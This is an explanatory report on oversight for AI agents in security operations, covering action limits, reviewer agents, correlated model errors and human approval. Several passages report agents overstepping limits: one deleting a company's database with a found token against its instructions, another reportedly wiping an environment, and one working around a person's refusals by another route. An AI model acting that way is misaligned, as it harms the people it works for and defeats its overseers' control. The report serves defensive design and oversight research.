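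In April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Daily WTF, the agent had a problem with a credential during a routine task and decided to delete a storage volume and recreate it. It sent the delete command using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete storage.

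*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent reportedly had instructions not to take destructive actions without permission, and it listed the rules it had broken when Crane asked for an explanation. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

Tom's Hardware reported that the hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the system accepted the command because the token was valid. The token had the widest access Railway offers, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but commands sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway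 has since applied the delay to both.

The other case is disputed. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays a Financial Times report that in late 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment" and caused an outage. An AWS employee quoted by The Decoder said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, not AI, and that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. It says the event affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one region.

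Both explanations can be true. The role allowed the agent to take the action, and the agent, if the report is right, chose to take it. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which would help under either explanation.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Each of the common technical limits on an agent's actions leaves some errors uncaught:

| Limit | What it does in the backup case | What it fails to catch |
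|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of permitted actions | Lets the agent disable an account but not delete a server | A permitted action on the wrong account or at the wrong time |
| Narrow credentials | Let the agent change accounts but not payment records | Harm within that scope, or a stronger credential that the agent finds elsewhere |
| Trial run | Shows what a command would change without changing it | Effects on other systems, and changes made after the trial |
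| Lock | Keeps other agents from changing the account until the first agent has finished | Changes by anyone who does not use the lock, and errors in the plan itself |
| Re-check just before execution | Cancels the command if the account has changed | Later changes, and changes to anything the check does not cover |

A fixed list of permitted actions would not have protected the payments, because a security team would permit disabling an account. The list also works only if the agent has no other route to the system. Railway's newer connection offers only predefined tools, but one of those tools could still do harm, and an agent that finds a powerful token can avoid the tools altogether, as the Cursor agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot "go rogue" through this connection is therefore too strong.

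A trial run of the backup plan might report "one account disabled", which is accurate but does not cover payments. A full rehearsal on a copy would reveal more, but Lyu and colleagues note that teams often cannot copy live databases and clusters.

Locks can cause long waits because an agent may hold one for minutes while its model generates a response. In the ten tasks by Lyu and colleagues, agents that used locks got stuck waiting for one another an average of 0.81 times per trial. They finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents that took turns. The researchers also tried letting agents work without locks and restarting an agent if the information it was using had changed. This was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

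The CoAgent system notifies an agent when another agent has changed something it relied on, and the notified agent decides what to repair. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, and almost as accurate. However, in 5% of trials the inexpensive model in the test misjudged whether a change mattered, and the method only works if actions can be reversed. Most incidents need many searches but only a few changes, so it may be enough to use a simpler arrangement in which several agents investigate in parallel but only one at a time can change live systems.

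Re-checking cannot remove the gap completely if the check and the action are separate steps. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studied agents that use web browsers and found that a page can change after an agent chooses a button but before it clicks. A safer approach is for the system that makes the change to do the check itself, in the same operation. The agent would send the command to disable the account together with the version of the account record it had read, and the system would refuse the command if the version had changed.

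But the account record may stay the same when another program starts using the account. If someone moves a second payment job to it at 02:25, the version will still match at 02:30, and the command will stop that job. So the final check also has to search again for programs that use the account.

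## When one agent approves another agent's plan

A program can confirm that the backup account has not changed since the planner read its record, but not that disabling the account is the right response to the theft. In many designs a reviewer agent makes that judgement, and once it records "approved", the agent that runs the commands has no reason to question them. Including a reviewer is little guarantee that errors will be caught, since the false claim that Xie and colleagues planted spread through whole teams that included reviewers.

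### What an approval should certify

An agent that approves the backup plan should confirm that the evidence supports the diagnosis, that the action fits the diagnosis, that the agent has the authority to allow the action, and that only the plan it reviewed will run.

The diagnosis is that a thief is using the account from an employee's laptop. To certify the diagnosis, the approver has to see the login records showing the laptop and evidence that a search of the change register ran successfully and found no new backup job. To certify the action, it has to work out how the commands will affect the thief and everyone else. A plan that disables the account but leaves the thief's sessions open doesn't fit the diagnosis, even if every fact in the plan is correct.

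An agent's authority to approve a plan depends on the rules in force at the time, and the agent may retrieve old ones. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk limit the company had replaced a year earlier. The search index held both versions and did not mark the current one. The paper proposes giving agents only documents that a named person has approved, each with its version history. On 30 questions designed to bring up outdated documents, this method produced acceptable answers 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for keyword search. That is a difference of only one or two questions, so the reasoning behind the method supports it more than this test does.

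The commands also have to match the plan. "Disable the backup account" could become a command that affects one server or the whole company, so the approver should see the exact commands. The workflow can then store the approval with a hash of those commands, a short code that changes if their text changes. The program that runs the commands can refuse any that don't match the hash. The system may have changed since the approval even if the commands haven't, so the workflow still needs the re-check just before execution.

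### How approvals go unverified

An unverified approval is one that an agent gives without checking the evidence, the proposed action or the current state of the system. There are several ways for this to happen:

| What the approver does | What nobody has established |
|---|---|
| Reads only the planner's summary | Whether the evidence supports the diagnosis |
| Reads a full report but cannot query the logs | Whether the report is accurate and complete |
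| Assumes that an earlier agent has checked | Whether anyone has looked at the evidence |
| Checks that the plan is complete and well written | What the action will do to payments |
| Applies an outdated policy | Whether the approver may allow the action |
| Approves a description and leaves the commands to another agent | What will run |
| Approves at 02:20 an action that runs at 02:30 | Whether the facts still hold |

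Each agent may be acting reasonably when it assumes that another has done a check, even if none has. For example, the triage agent finds the change register offline and expects the planner to try it again. The planner assumes from the escalation that triage has ruled out a backup job as the cause, and the approver relies on both. The incident record then shows three agents agreeing, although none has read the register.

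*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested how well reviewers judge an agent's work when they see only a summary. Seven models judged finished agent runs from four benchmarks, using different views of each run. One view showed the full record, and another showed only that the agent had delegated part of the work and what result came back. Of the verdicts that were correct with the full record, 30.9% were wrong or missing with the delegated view. Restoring the hidden records across all the reduced views tested corrected 85.5% of the failed verdicts, while only 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct were no longer correct.

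Missing evidence doesn't explain all of these failures. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking them again with the same reduced evidence repaired 23% to 33% of the failed verdicts, so some verdicts were unstable. Restoring the names of the actions and tools, without their contents, repaired 34% to 54%, and restoring the exact records repaired 74% to 83%. A planner that lists its searches without their results therefore gives the approver only part of what it needs.

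The reviewer's instructions changed how it failed. Sheshanarayana and Goli tested reviewers with a view that showed several operations as one. Reviewers that gave a verdict directly turned 15.8% of their correct verdicts into wrong ones and withheld a verdict in 0.7% of cases. Reviewers that first had to cite their evidence and say whether it was sufficient gave wrong verdicts in 10.6% of cases and withheld a verdict in 24.0%. Sheshanarayana and Goli count both outcomes as failures, but a person can take over when an approver withholds its verdict, whereas a wrong verdict may let a harmful plan through. The more cautious instructions are therefore probably better for approvals, even though they led to more failures overall.

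Letting the reviewer request hidden records helped some models. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, failures with the delegated view fell on all four benchmarks, including from 10.6% to 4.1% on one that tests safety judgements. With GPT-OSS 120B, failures rose from 17.0% to 54.6% on another benchmark. An approver needs access to the logs, but a SOC should test whether its model uses that access well.

### Agentra's review loop

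Patel, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Agentra*, built a system for intrusion response around separate planning and approval. It starts after a detection tool has issued an alert:

1. A program turns the alert into a structured record with a suspected cause, a timeline and a snapshot of the relevant data.
2. The Moderator, an agent, retrieves company documents and outside threat information. It removes or rewrites suspicious material before the Planner sees it.
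3. The Planner drafts a response plan. It cannot act on any system.
4. One or more Validators vote to approve or reject the plan and give their reasons. A rejected plan goes back to the Planner for revision. After a fixed number of rounds without approval, the case goes to the SOC with a transcript.
5. An analyst accepts or rejects the approved plan.
6. A program compares the affected systems with their state at planning time. If they have changed in a way that matters to the plan, the approval is void.
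7. The Executor carries out each action, provided it is in a catalogue of permitted actions, doesn't conflict with earlier ones, and has authorisation at the level its risk score requires.

The design does well on authority and on making sure that what runs is what the analyst approved. The state check is especially useful, but it happens only once, before the first action, so the later actions in a ten-action plan could still run on old information.

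Agentra is weaker at checking the diagnosis. Its agents work from the structured record and cannot read the raw logs, so a Validator can judge whether disabling the account is the right response to a stolen password, but has little way to find out that the password was never stolen. The Validator also receives the Planner's reasoning, which could lead it to the same mistake. AIDA withholds that reasoning from its Adversary.

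### What the Validator added

Patel and colleagues tested Agentra on 120 events from three public security datasets, 58 of them attacks. They started with a fixed catalogue of playbooks and added one component at a time, using five pairings of models as Planner and Validator. *Recall* is the share of attacks for which the plan named at least one suitable countermeasure. A plan counted as harmful if it recommended an irreversible action in response to an event from the early, exploratory stage of an attack. The table gives the results for the two pairings with the most capable Planners.

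| Version | Harmful plans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Foundation-Sec-8B as Validator | Recall | Harmful plans, GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Validator | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed playbooks | 0.0% | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.55 |
| + Planner | 16.0% | 0.90 | 14.2% | 0.91 |
| + Validator | 17.5% | 0.90 | 33.3% | 0.14 |
| + Moderator and threat information | 0.9% | 0.97 | 0.0% | 0.62 |
| + Company configuration | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.57 |

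With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Planner, the share of harmful plans went from 16.0% to 17.5% when the Validator was added. The difference is about two plans across 120 events, so the Validator probably had no effect. The Validator was a small model specialised in security, reviewing the work of a much larger one.

With GPT-5 as Planner, the Validator was so strict that it rejected most plans, and many cases reached the ten-minute debate limit. Recall fell from 0.91 to 0.14. The harmful share rose to 33.3%, probably because so few plans were left that a handful of harmful ones made up a large part of the total. Adding the Validator raised the harmful share in four of the five pairings and lowered F1 in four.

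*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) argues that designers who add a reviewer must also decide when its recommendation can overrule the agent responsible for the original decision. In experiments with two models and two artificial domains, no single rule was best in every case. Giving reviewers an explicit list of actions to choose from stopped one model from changing correct decisions to wrong ones, but that model then also failed to make useful corrections. The strict Validator in Agentra had a similar problem, because it blocked bad plans largely by blocking plans in general.

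The next component brought the larger gains. It supplied threat information, which the Moderator screened, and checked each plan's countermeasures against D3FEND, a standard catalogue of defensive techniques published by the research organisation MITRE. Harmful plans fell to at most 0.9% in every pairing. The share of named countermeasures that were suitable rose from 0.15 to 0.68 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Planner and from 0.20 to 0.95 with GPT-5.

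These additions were made together, so their separate effects are unknown. The scoring also counts D3FEND labels, which the new check controls, so some of the improvement may reflect better labelling rather than better plans. Every later version kept the Validator, so the test can't show whether the system still needs one once the Planner has good information.

The results on false alarms show the weakness in the diagnosis. The published rates imply that 30 of the harmless events were falsely labeled with an attack technique. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned a response to 29 of them. The number was 25 with the Validator and 27 in the complete system. The pairing with the highest F1 score (0.84, compared with 0.61 for the fixed playbooks) still responded to 14. An approver that accepts an alert's label can approve a well-designed response to an attack that never happened.

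Patel and colleagues report a single run with one random seed, so their results don't show how much outcomes vary by chance. They used one Validator at a time and did not test a vote among several. A program simulated the analyst's approval, so the results don't show how many bad plans a person would have stopped. They estimated harm from a fixed map of dependencies, without running any plans. Their definition of harm would miss the central danger in the backup case, because disabling an account is reversible even if it stops payments for an hour.

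### What a second agreement is worth

Agentra's general design allows for several Validators, and two approvals sound much safer than one. How much safer they are depends on whether the reviewers make mistakes on the same plans. Let *q₁* and *q₂* be the shares of faulty plans that two reviewers wrongly approve, and let *r* be the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both approve a faulty plan is

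*Joint miss = q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))*

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two models that accept the same false claim. It follows from the definition of correlation. The first term is the overlap expected if the models' mistakes are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from errors they share.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty plans, so either one alone would let through 100 out of 1,000. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faulty plans, and 10 get through. If *r* is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, and 55 get through.

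When both reviewers have the same miss rate *q*, the formula also gives the chance that the second reviewer misses a fault that the first has missed:

*q + r(1 − q)*

In the example this is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%, so a reviewer that normally misses 10% of faults would miss more than half of those the first agent missed. As *q* gets smaller, the result approaches *r*, so correlation matters more as reviewers improve. If two reviewers each miss 1% of faults, both would miss 0.01% if they were independent, but about 0.5%, or 50 times as many, if their correlation were 0.5.

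The triage results in ALERT-BENCH allow a check on real decisions. If the five approaches' mistakes were independent, the share of the 225 attack alerts that all of them missed would be the product of their miss rates,

*(91 × 115 × 116 × 122 × 158) / 225⁵ ≈ 0.041*

which is about 9 alerts. Tsegai and colleagues report that all five missed 26. The overlap among correct decisions was stronger still. Independence predicts that all five would catch about 4 attack alerts, and they caught 32.

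AIDA ran on GPT-4.1, as did the five other approaches, and it escalated 23 of the 26 alerts that all five had missed. Most of these shared misses were therefore within the model's ability and came from how the approaches searched and what the model was told. Some alerts were also harder than others. Twenty of the 26 came from the WordPress scan, and two had log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and process number, so another model reading only those two lines would have had no better chance of catching them.

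A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five approaches recommended it would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but it would also have sent 143 harmless ones to analysts. AIDA caught more attacks with far fewer false alarms, so one better investigation worked much better than combining the answers of several flawed ones.

### How correlated models' errors are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. To express what this costs, Kohli calculates how many independent judges would be worth as much as a panel of *k* correlated ones:

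*Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)*

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give.

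The test items were often ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared "errors" may reflect a common interpretation. This can't fully explain the result, because the models also amounted to about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Models have also shared errors in other tests, though none involved approving incident plans. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that is usual among people. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two developers all failed on six of 46 difficult science questions. When models from both developers chose the same wrong answer, they were highly confident in it, so asking each reviewer how sure it was would not have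 exposed the mistake. The number of shared errors was too small to rule out chance.

Some vendors are far more optimistic. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), all at the company Lyzr, say in *The Six Sigma Agent* that voting among up to 13 cheap models cuts errors from 5% to 3.4 per million. That figure relies on errors being almost independent. They report a correlation of 0.42 within one model and about 0.08 across model families. At 0.08, the paper's formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of up to 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or about 4,000 per million, so even if the low correlation is right, it doesn't guarantee anything close to the advertised reliability.

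Adding more approvals in sequence has the same problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works through a case in which half of the initial answers are wrong and each check catches 70% of errors. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the results would be right. With a correlation of 0.3, 95.3% would be right, so failures would be about 20 times as common as an engineer would expect if they assumed independence.

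### Agents that go along with earlier answers

Two reviewers can also make the same mistake because one has read the other's answer. Suppose an approver copies the planner's verdict in a fraction *c* of cases and otherwise judges independently with the same miss rate as the planner. The correlation *r* between their misses is then *c*. This correlation comes from the workflow, so an engineer can reduce it without changing the models.

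*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured how often models give way to others. In each trial, a model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. Across 12 open-weight models and nine tasks, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. If *c* is 13.3%, two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults would jointly miss 2.2% instead of 1%.

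The rate rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the model in the same group as the other participants, and fell to 7.6% when it placed them in a different group. Even the meaningless names "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect. The lower rate doesn't mean that the models examined the answers more carefully, since the evidence was the same.

When everyone belonged to the model's own group, adding one correct answer among the wrong ones barely changed how often the model went along with the wrong majority. When the correct answer came from an outsider, that rate rose to 21.4%. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a related bias, in which a central agent agreed more often with agents built on its own model than with agents built on another. If these results carry over to a SOC, a coordinator might discount a sound objection because it came from a different developer's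 reviewer. Removing model names and group labels from messages would be a simple precaution.

Asking models to reason before answering cut the basic rate from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group labels. Seven unanimous participants also exert more pressure than the one or two earlier agents in a typical approval, so the rates in a SOC could be lower. But an approver usually sees a reasoned case for the plan, which may be more persuasive than a bare answer.

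The most direct remedy is to let the approver examine the evidence and record its own verdict before it sees anyone else's. Song describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director in which the later agents could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. A small pilot is weak evidence, but hiding earlier verdicts has little downside. The approver still needs to know which searches failed, so the workflow should pass on the evidence and hide only the conclusions.

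### When another check helps

Using a different model helps most if that model is also a good reviewer. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, two reviews by the model that had written the work, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised the share to 56.7%. However, this mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A small outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

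Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 15 open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a SOC should test the pair it plans to use by giving both reviewers a set of plans with known faults and counting how many both approve.

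An approver that checks different evidence can correct mistakes that a different model would repeat if given the same evidence. If the triage agent judged the backup logins from the SIEM, the approver should itself read the change register and look up the laptop. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), one agent gathers evidence and proposes claims. Another checks each claim against its original source and returns the ones it rejects with a reason. On a benchmark of real agent errors, this system beat the benchmark's own model-based judge on all three quality measures.

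Running a test is better still, when one exists. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that breaks a finished task into claims, runs checks on them and keeps the results with its verdict. Across 445 recorded command-line runs, it was more accurate than the best reviewer that relied only on a model's judgement. In one case it found a program that had passed the benchmark but broke a stated requirement, and it kept an example that reproduced the failure. For the backup plan, an equivalent test would be to send a small payment through the new account before anyone disables the old one.

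Deterministic checks run in ordinary code, so they don't share a language model's blind spots. Code can confirm that the plan names the right account, that the policy is the current version, and that the payment service no longer uses the old password. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) examines where such a check adds most to a panel of models, and cites a system that calls a logic solver when five models split three to two. This saves computing, because the solver runs only when one vote could change the result. But the solver doesn't run when all five models are wrong, as Kohli's nine judges were on 51 items. The checks should run before an action as disruptive as disabling the backup account, even if every reviewer agrees.

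Code can also reveal some shared errors when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims in separate questions. In the backup case, one claim would be "an approved change covers these logins" and the other "no approved change covers these logins". A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't catch a shared error when both reviewers accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

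*PRIME* (2026) combines several of these ideas. Before a review starts, a fixed program lists the evidence that each conclusion requires. As the agent works, a ledger marks each item as true, false or unknown. If the change register is offline, for example, the items that depend on it stay unknown. Anyone with the program and the ledger can then verify that the required evidence was on record, without trusting the agent. The system compares the recorded evidence with the program's requirements, but it doesn't test whether either is correct. If an attacker has used an administrator's account to file a false change record, the ledger will mark the change as approved.

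## Where people decide, and what they can check

A human checkpoint is a point where the workflow waits for a person, or where a person reviews its work. In the backup case, a person can expose a false change record by phoning the administrator whose account filed it. The agents cannot do that, and an intruder may have reached any of the systems they read. A person can also ask the owner of the payment process what happens if payments stop at 02:30. But people work slowly, few are available, and they sometimes approve things without looking. The value of a checkpoint therefore depends on where it is in the workflow and what the person can see there.

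### Four places for a checkpoint

| Position | What a person can catch there | What gets past | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an alert is closed | Wrong dismissals | Bad plans, which come later | The alert waits in a queue, and so does any real attack |
| Before an action | A wrong diagnosis, target or command, and side effects the agents overlooked | Attacks that the triage agent dismissed | Minutes to hours, during which the attacker keeps access |
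| During execution, with power to stop it | Damage that shows while the work is under way | Actions that finish in seconds, and damage that shows later | Almost none |
| After the fact, by sampling | Wrong dismissals and mistakes that recur | Anything outside the sample | None, but any harm has already begun |

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person checks an action before an agent takes it. That check does nothing about an attack whose alert the triage agent has already closed, so a SOC that relies on it alone has no human check on its most damaging kind of error.

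A person can stop an action halfway only if it lasts long enough for them to intervene. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A workflow can allow more time by working in stages, for instance by blocking the backup account on five of 40 servers, then waiting two minutes before continuing. If a payment fails after the first five, a person can cancel the block on the other 35. The stop control should revoke the agent's credential, because a message telling the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys it.

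Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts takes little time but finds rare mistakes slowly. Suppose agents close 8,000 alerts a day and one in 1,000 is a real attack, or eight a day. A random sample of 200 closures has an 18% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). Reviewers can improve the odds by choosing closures that are more likely to be wrong. In ALERT-BENCH, about 18% of the closures that followed only empty searches were missed attacks, compared with about 9% of the other closures. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often the agents are wrong.

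### Which actions should wait for a person

Waiting for approval has a price when the attack is real. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm it would then do, *c* the share of wrong actions that the approver would stop, and *W* the harm the attacker does during the wait. Approval is worth the delay if

*c × p × H > (1 − p) × W*

In an invented example, wrongly isolating an ordinary server costs $5,000, the agent is wrong 2% of the time, and the approver catches half of its mistakes. The left side is 0.5 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $50, so approval is worthwhile only if the thief would do less than about $51 of damage during the wait. Disabling the backup account might cost $200,000 in failed payments and be the wrong choice 20% of the time. The left side is now 0.5 × 0.2 × $200,000 = $20,000, so approval is worthwhile unless the thief would do more than $25,000 of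 damage. The calculation leaves out the approver's time and the correct actions that the approver wrongly rejects, both of which make approval less worthwhile.

Nobody will have these figures at 02:15, so the SOC needs a simpler rule that it has agreed beforehand. The harm from a wrong action depends on how important the asset is, on the blast radius (how many systems and people the action would affect if it were wrong) and on whether anyone can undo it:

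1. If an action changes nothing, the agent carries it out, and people review a sample later.
2. If it affects one replaceable system and the agent can undo it within minutes, the agent acts at once and notifies a person who can reverse it.
3. If it affects an important service or many systems, a person approves it first, even if it is reversible.
4. If nobody can undo it, a person always approves it, and the agent first takes a reversible step that makes waiting safe.

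Agentra ties the authorisation an action needs to a risk score in a similar way. Applied to the backup case, the rule gives these results:

| Action | Importance and blast radius | Can anyone undo it? | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Changes no system | Nothing to undo | Sample afterwards |
| Isolate one ordinary server | One machine, whose users lose it for a while | Yes, within minutes | Act, notify, allow a person to reverse it |
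| Disable the backup account | Payments, and backups on many servers | The setting, yes; a missed payment deadline, no | Approval by the SOC and the payment owner |
| Wipe the employee's laptop | One machine, but perhaps the only evidence of how the thief got in | No | Approval every time, after isolating the laptop |

Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences. An administrator can re-enable the account in seconds, but a supplier who needed the money at 02:30 still didn't get it. The server's place in the table also depends on what it runs, and an action on the one that runs the payment process would need approval.

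Waiting sometimes does more harm than a disruptive action. The backup account logged in to 40 servers in five minutes, or eight a minute. Suppose the thief starts encrypting files at that pace and the on-call analyst needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and read the case. The thief could reach another 120 servers in that time, which would probably do far more damage than an hour without payments. The payment owner and the SOC can agree in advance that an agent may disable the account immediately and call them both if it detects files being encrypted on two servers.

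The agent can also often take a smaller action first. For example, it could block the account everywhere except on the payment server while it waits for a decision about that server. Every approval request should have a time limit and a stated default, because otherwise the account stays open if the analyst sleeps through the call.

### How many checks people can carry out

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and its agents pass 18.4% of them to people, the share AIDA escalated. At five minutes each, those 1,840 alerts would take about 153 hours to review. That would fill the eight-hour shifts of about 19 analysts, with no breaks or other duties.

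But AIDA's share comes from a test in which 18.0% of the alerts were attacks, and most of what it escalated was real. If *a* is the share of alerts that are attacks, then

*Share escalated = a × share of attacks caught + (1 − a) × share of harmless alerts escalated*

With ten attacks among 10,000 alerts, AIDA's rates of 96.9% and 1.2% give about 127 escalations a day. The rate for harmless alerts may not carry over to another SOC either, and it has a large effect on the workload:

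| Assumption for 10,000 alerts a day | Alerts for people | Hours at five minutes each | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA's 18.4% share carried over | 1,840 | 153 | 19 |
| Ten attacks, AIDA's error rates | 127 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Ten attacks, but 10% of harmless alerts escalated | 1,009 | 84 | 10.5 |
| Two-thirds escalated, as in Zane's test on a working SOC's alerts | 6,667 | 556 | 69 |

A SOC therefore has to measure the escalation rate on its own alerts before it can promise that a person will look at each one. Five minutes may be enough to read an agent's report, but Elastic puts a full investigation by an analyst at 30 minutes. At 30 minutes each, even 127 alerts would occupy eight analysts. Many SOCs don't have that many analysts to spare, since the survey reported by Kelly found that more than half of alerts go uninvestigated.

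In the 127-alert case, about 12 out of every 13 escalations would be false alarms. An analyst who has closed a dozen in a row may read the next one less carefully.

### When the agent has already given its verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own reading of the evidence. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured it in 167 professional security analysts. Each had to sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Fifty-two analysts worked without AI, and 56 saw the verdicts of Microsoft's triage agent and the reasons for them. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know an agent was involved.

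The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some by reversing verdicts and attaching a plausible explanation to each. Every queue contained one malicious email labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious".

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who agreed, having seen it | Analysts who reached the same answer without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrongly | 46% | 17% |
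| "Not malicious", rightly | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| "Malicious", rightly | 88% | 82% |

When the agent wrongly said the attack was harmless, the share of analysts who missed it nearly tripled, from about 9 of 52 to 26 of 56. The agent's false accusations had no clear effect (p = 0.57). Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts that activity is malicious. But about half of each group accepted the false accusation, so a person's approval would be a weak safeguard against acting on one.

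Bono advises letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it anyway. The time analysts spent supports this. Those who saw the verdicts spent roughly 37 minutes on the 20 emails the agent had cleared, and they caught the planted attack 54% of the time. That is more than an hour of reading per attack found, and in practice the agent would be wrong less often than in this test. (Bono's table labels the times as seconds, but they match the total for the queue only as minutes.) Analysts who had the verdicts and read only the emails the agent flagged found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI, and 83% of that gain came from skipping the rest.

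When one miss can do serious damage, as with an alert about a backup account, a SOC could instead have analysts review a small number of closed alerts without seeing the agent's conclusion. In the same results, analysts who did not know the verdict caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared. Analysts working this way would also raise more false alarms, since the group without AI called 35% of the harmless emails malicious.

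Two features of the trial limit how far this result generalizes. The planted errors involved emails that the real agent had judged correctly, and emails that do fool the agent may also be harder for people. Bono also told the analysts that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which made trusting them fairly reasonable. Still, SOC practitioners also worry about over-reliance on language models, which is a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a paper that draws on interviews with 25 of them.

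### When people approve one request after another

Approvers can also click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the largest measurement of how often people refuse dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

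Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that people had approved. People refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so people added almost nothing as a second check on single commands.

The testers had less at stake than a SOC analyst because they were working in a test environment, not on their own systems. Anthropic also sells the classifier. But its data from real use suggest a similar habit, as users approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of whole plans, however. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but users can also judge the goal set out in a plan more easily than a line of code.

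For the backup account, asking for one decision on a plan is therefore better than sending 40 requests to block the account on 40 servers. But the person deciding could easily miss the payment server in a list of 40 names, so the workflow should request a separate decision on such exceptions.

Some people respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files.

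A long record of approvals is also poor evidence that an action is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of growing trust. A SOC should not let an agent take an action on its own authority just because analysts have approved it 50 times.

The same work describes a practitioner who turned down several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. For example, if an analyst refuses to let an agent disable the backup account, the agent might change the account's password instead, which would also stop payments. A refusal needs to cover the effect, in this case stopping payments, as well as the particular command.

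### What the approver needs on the screen

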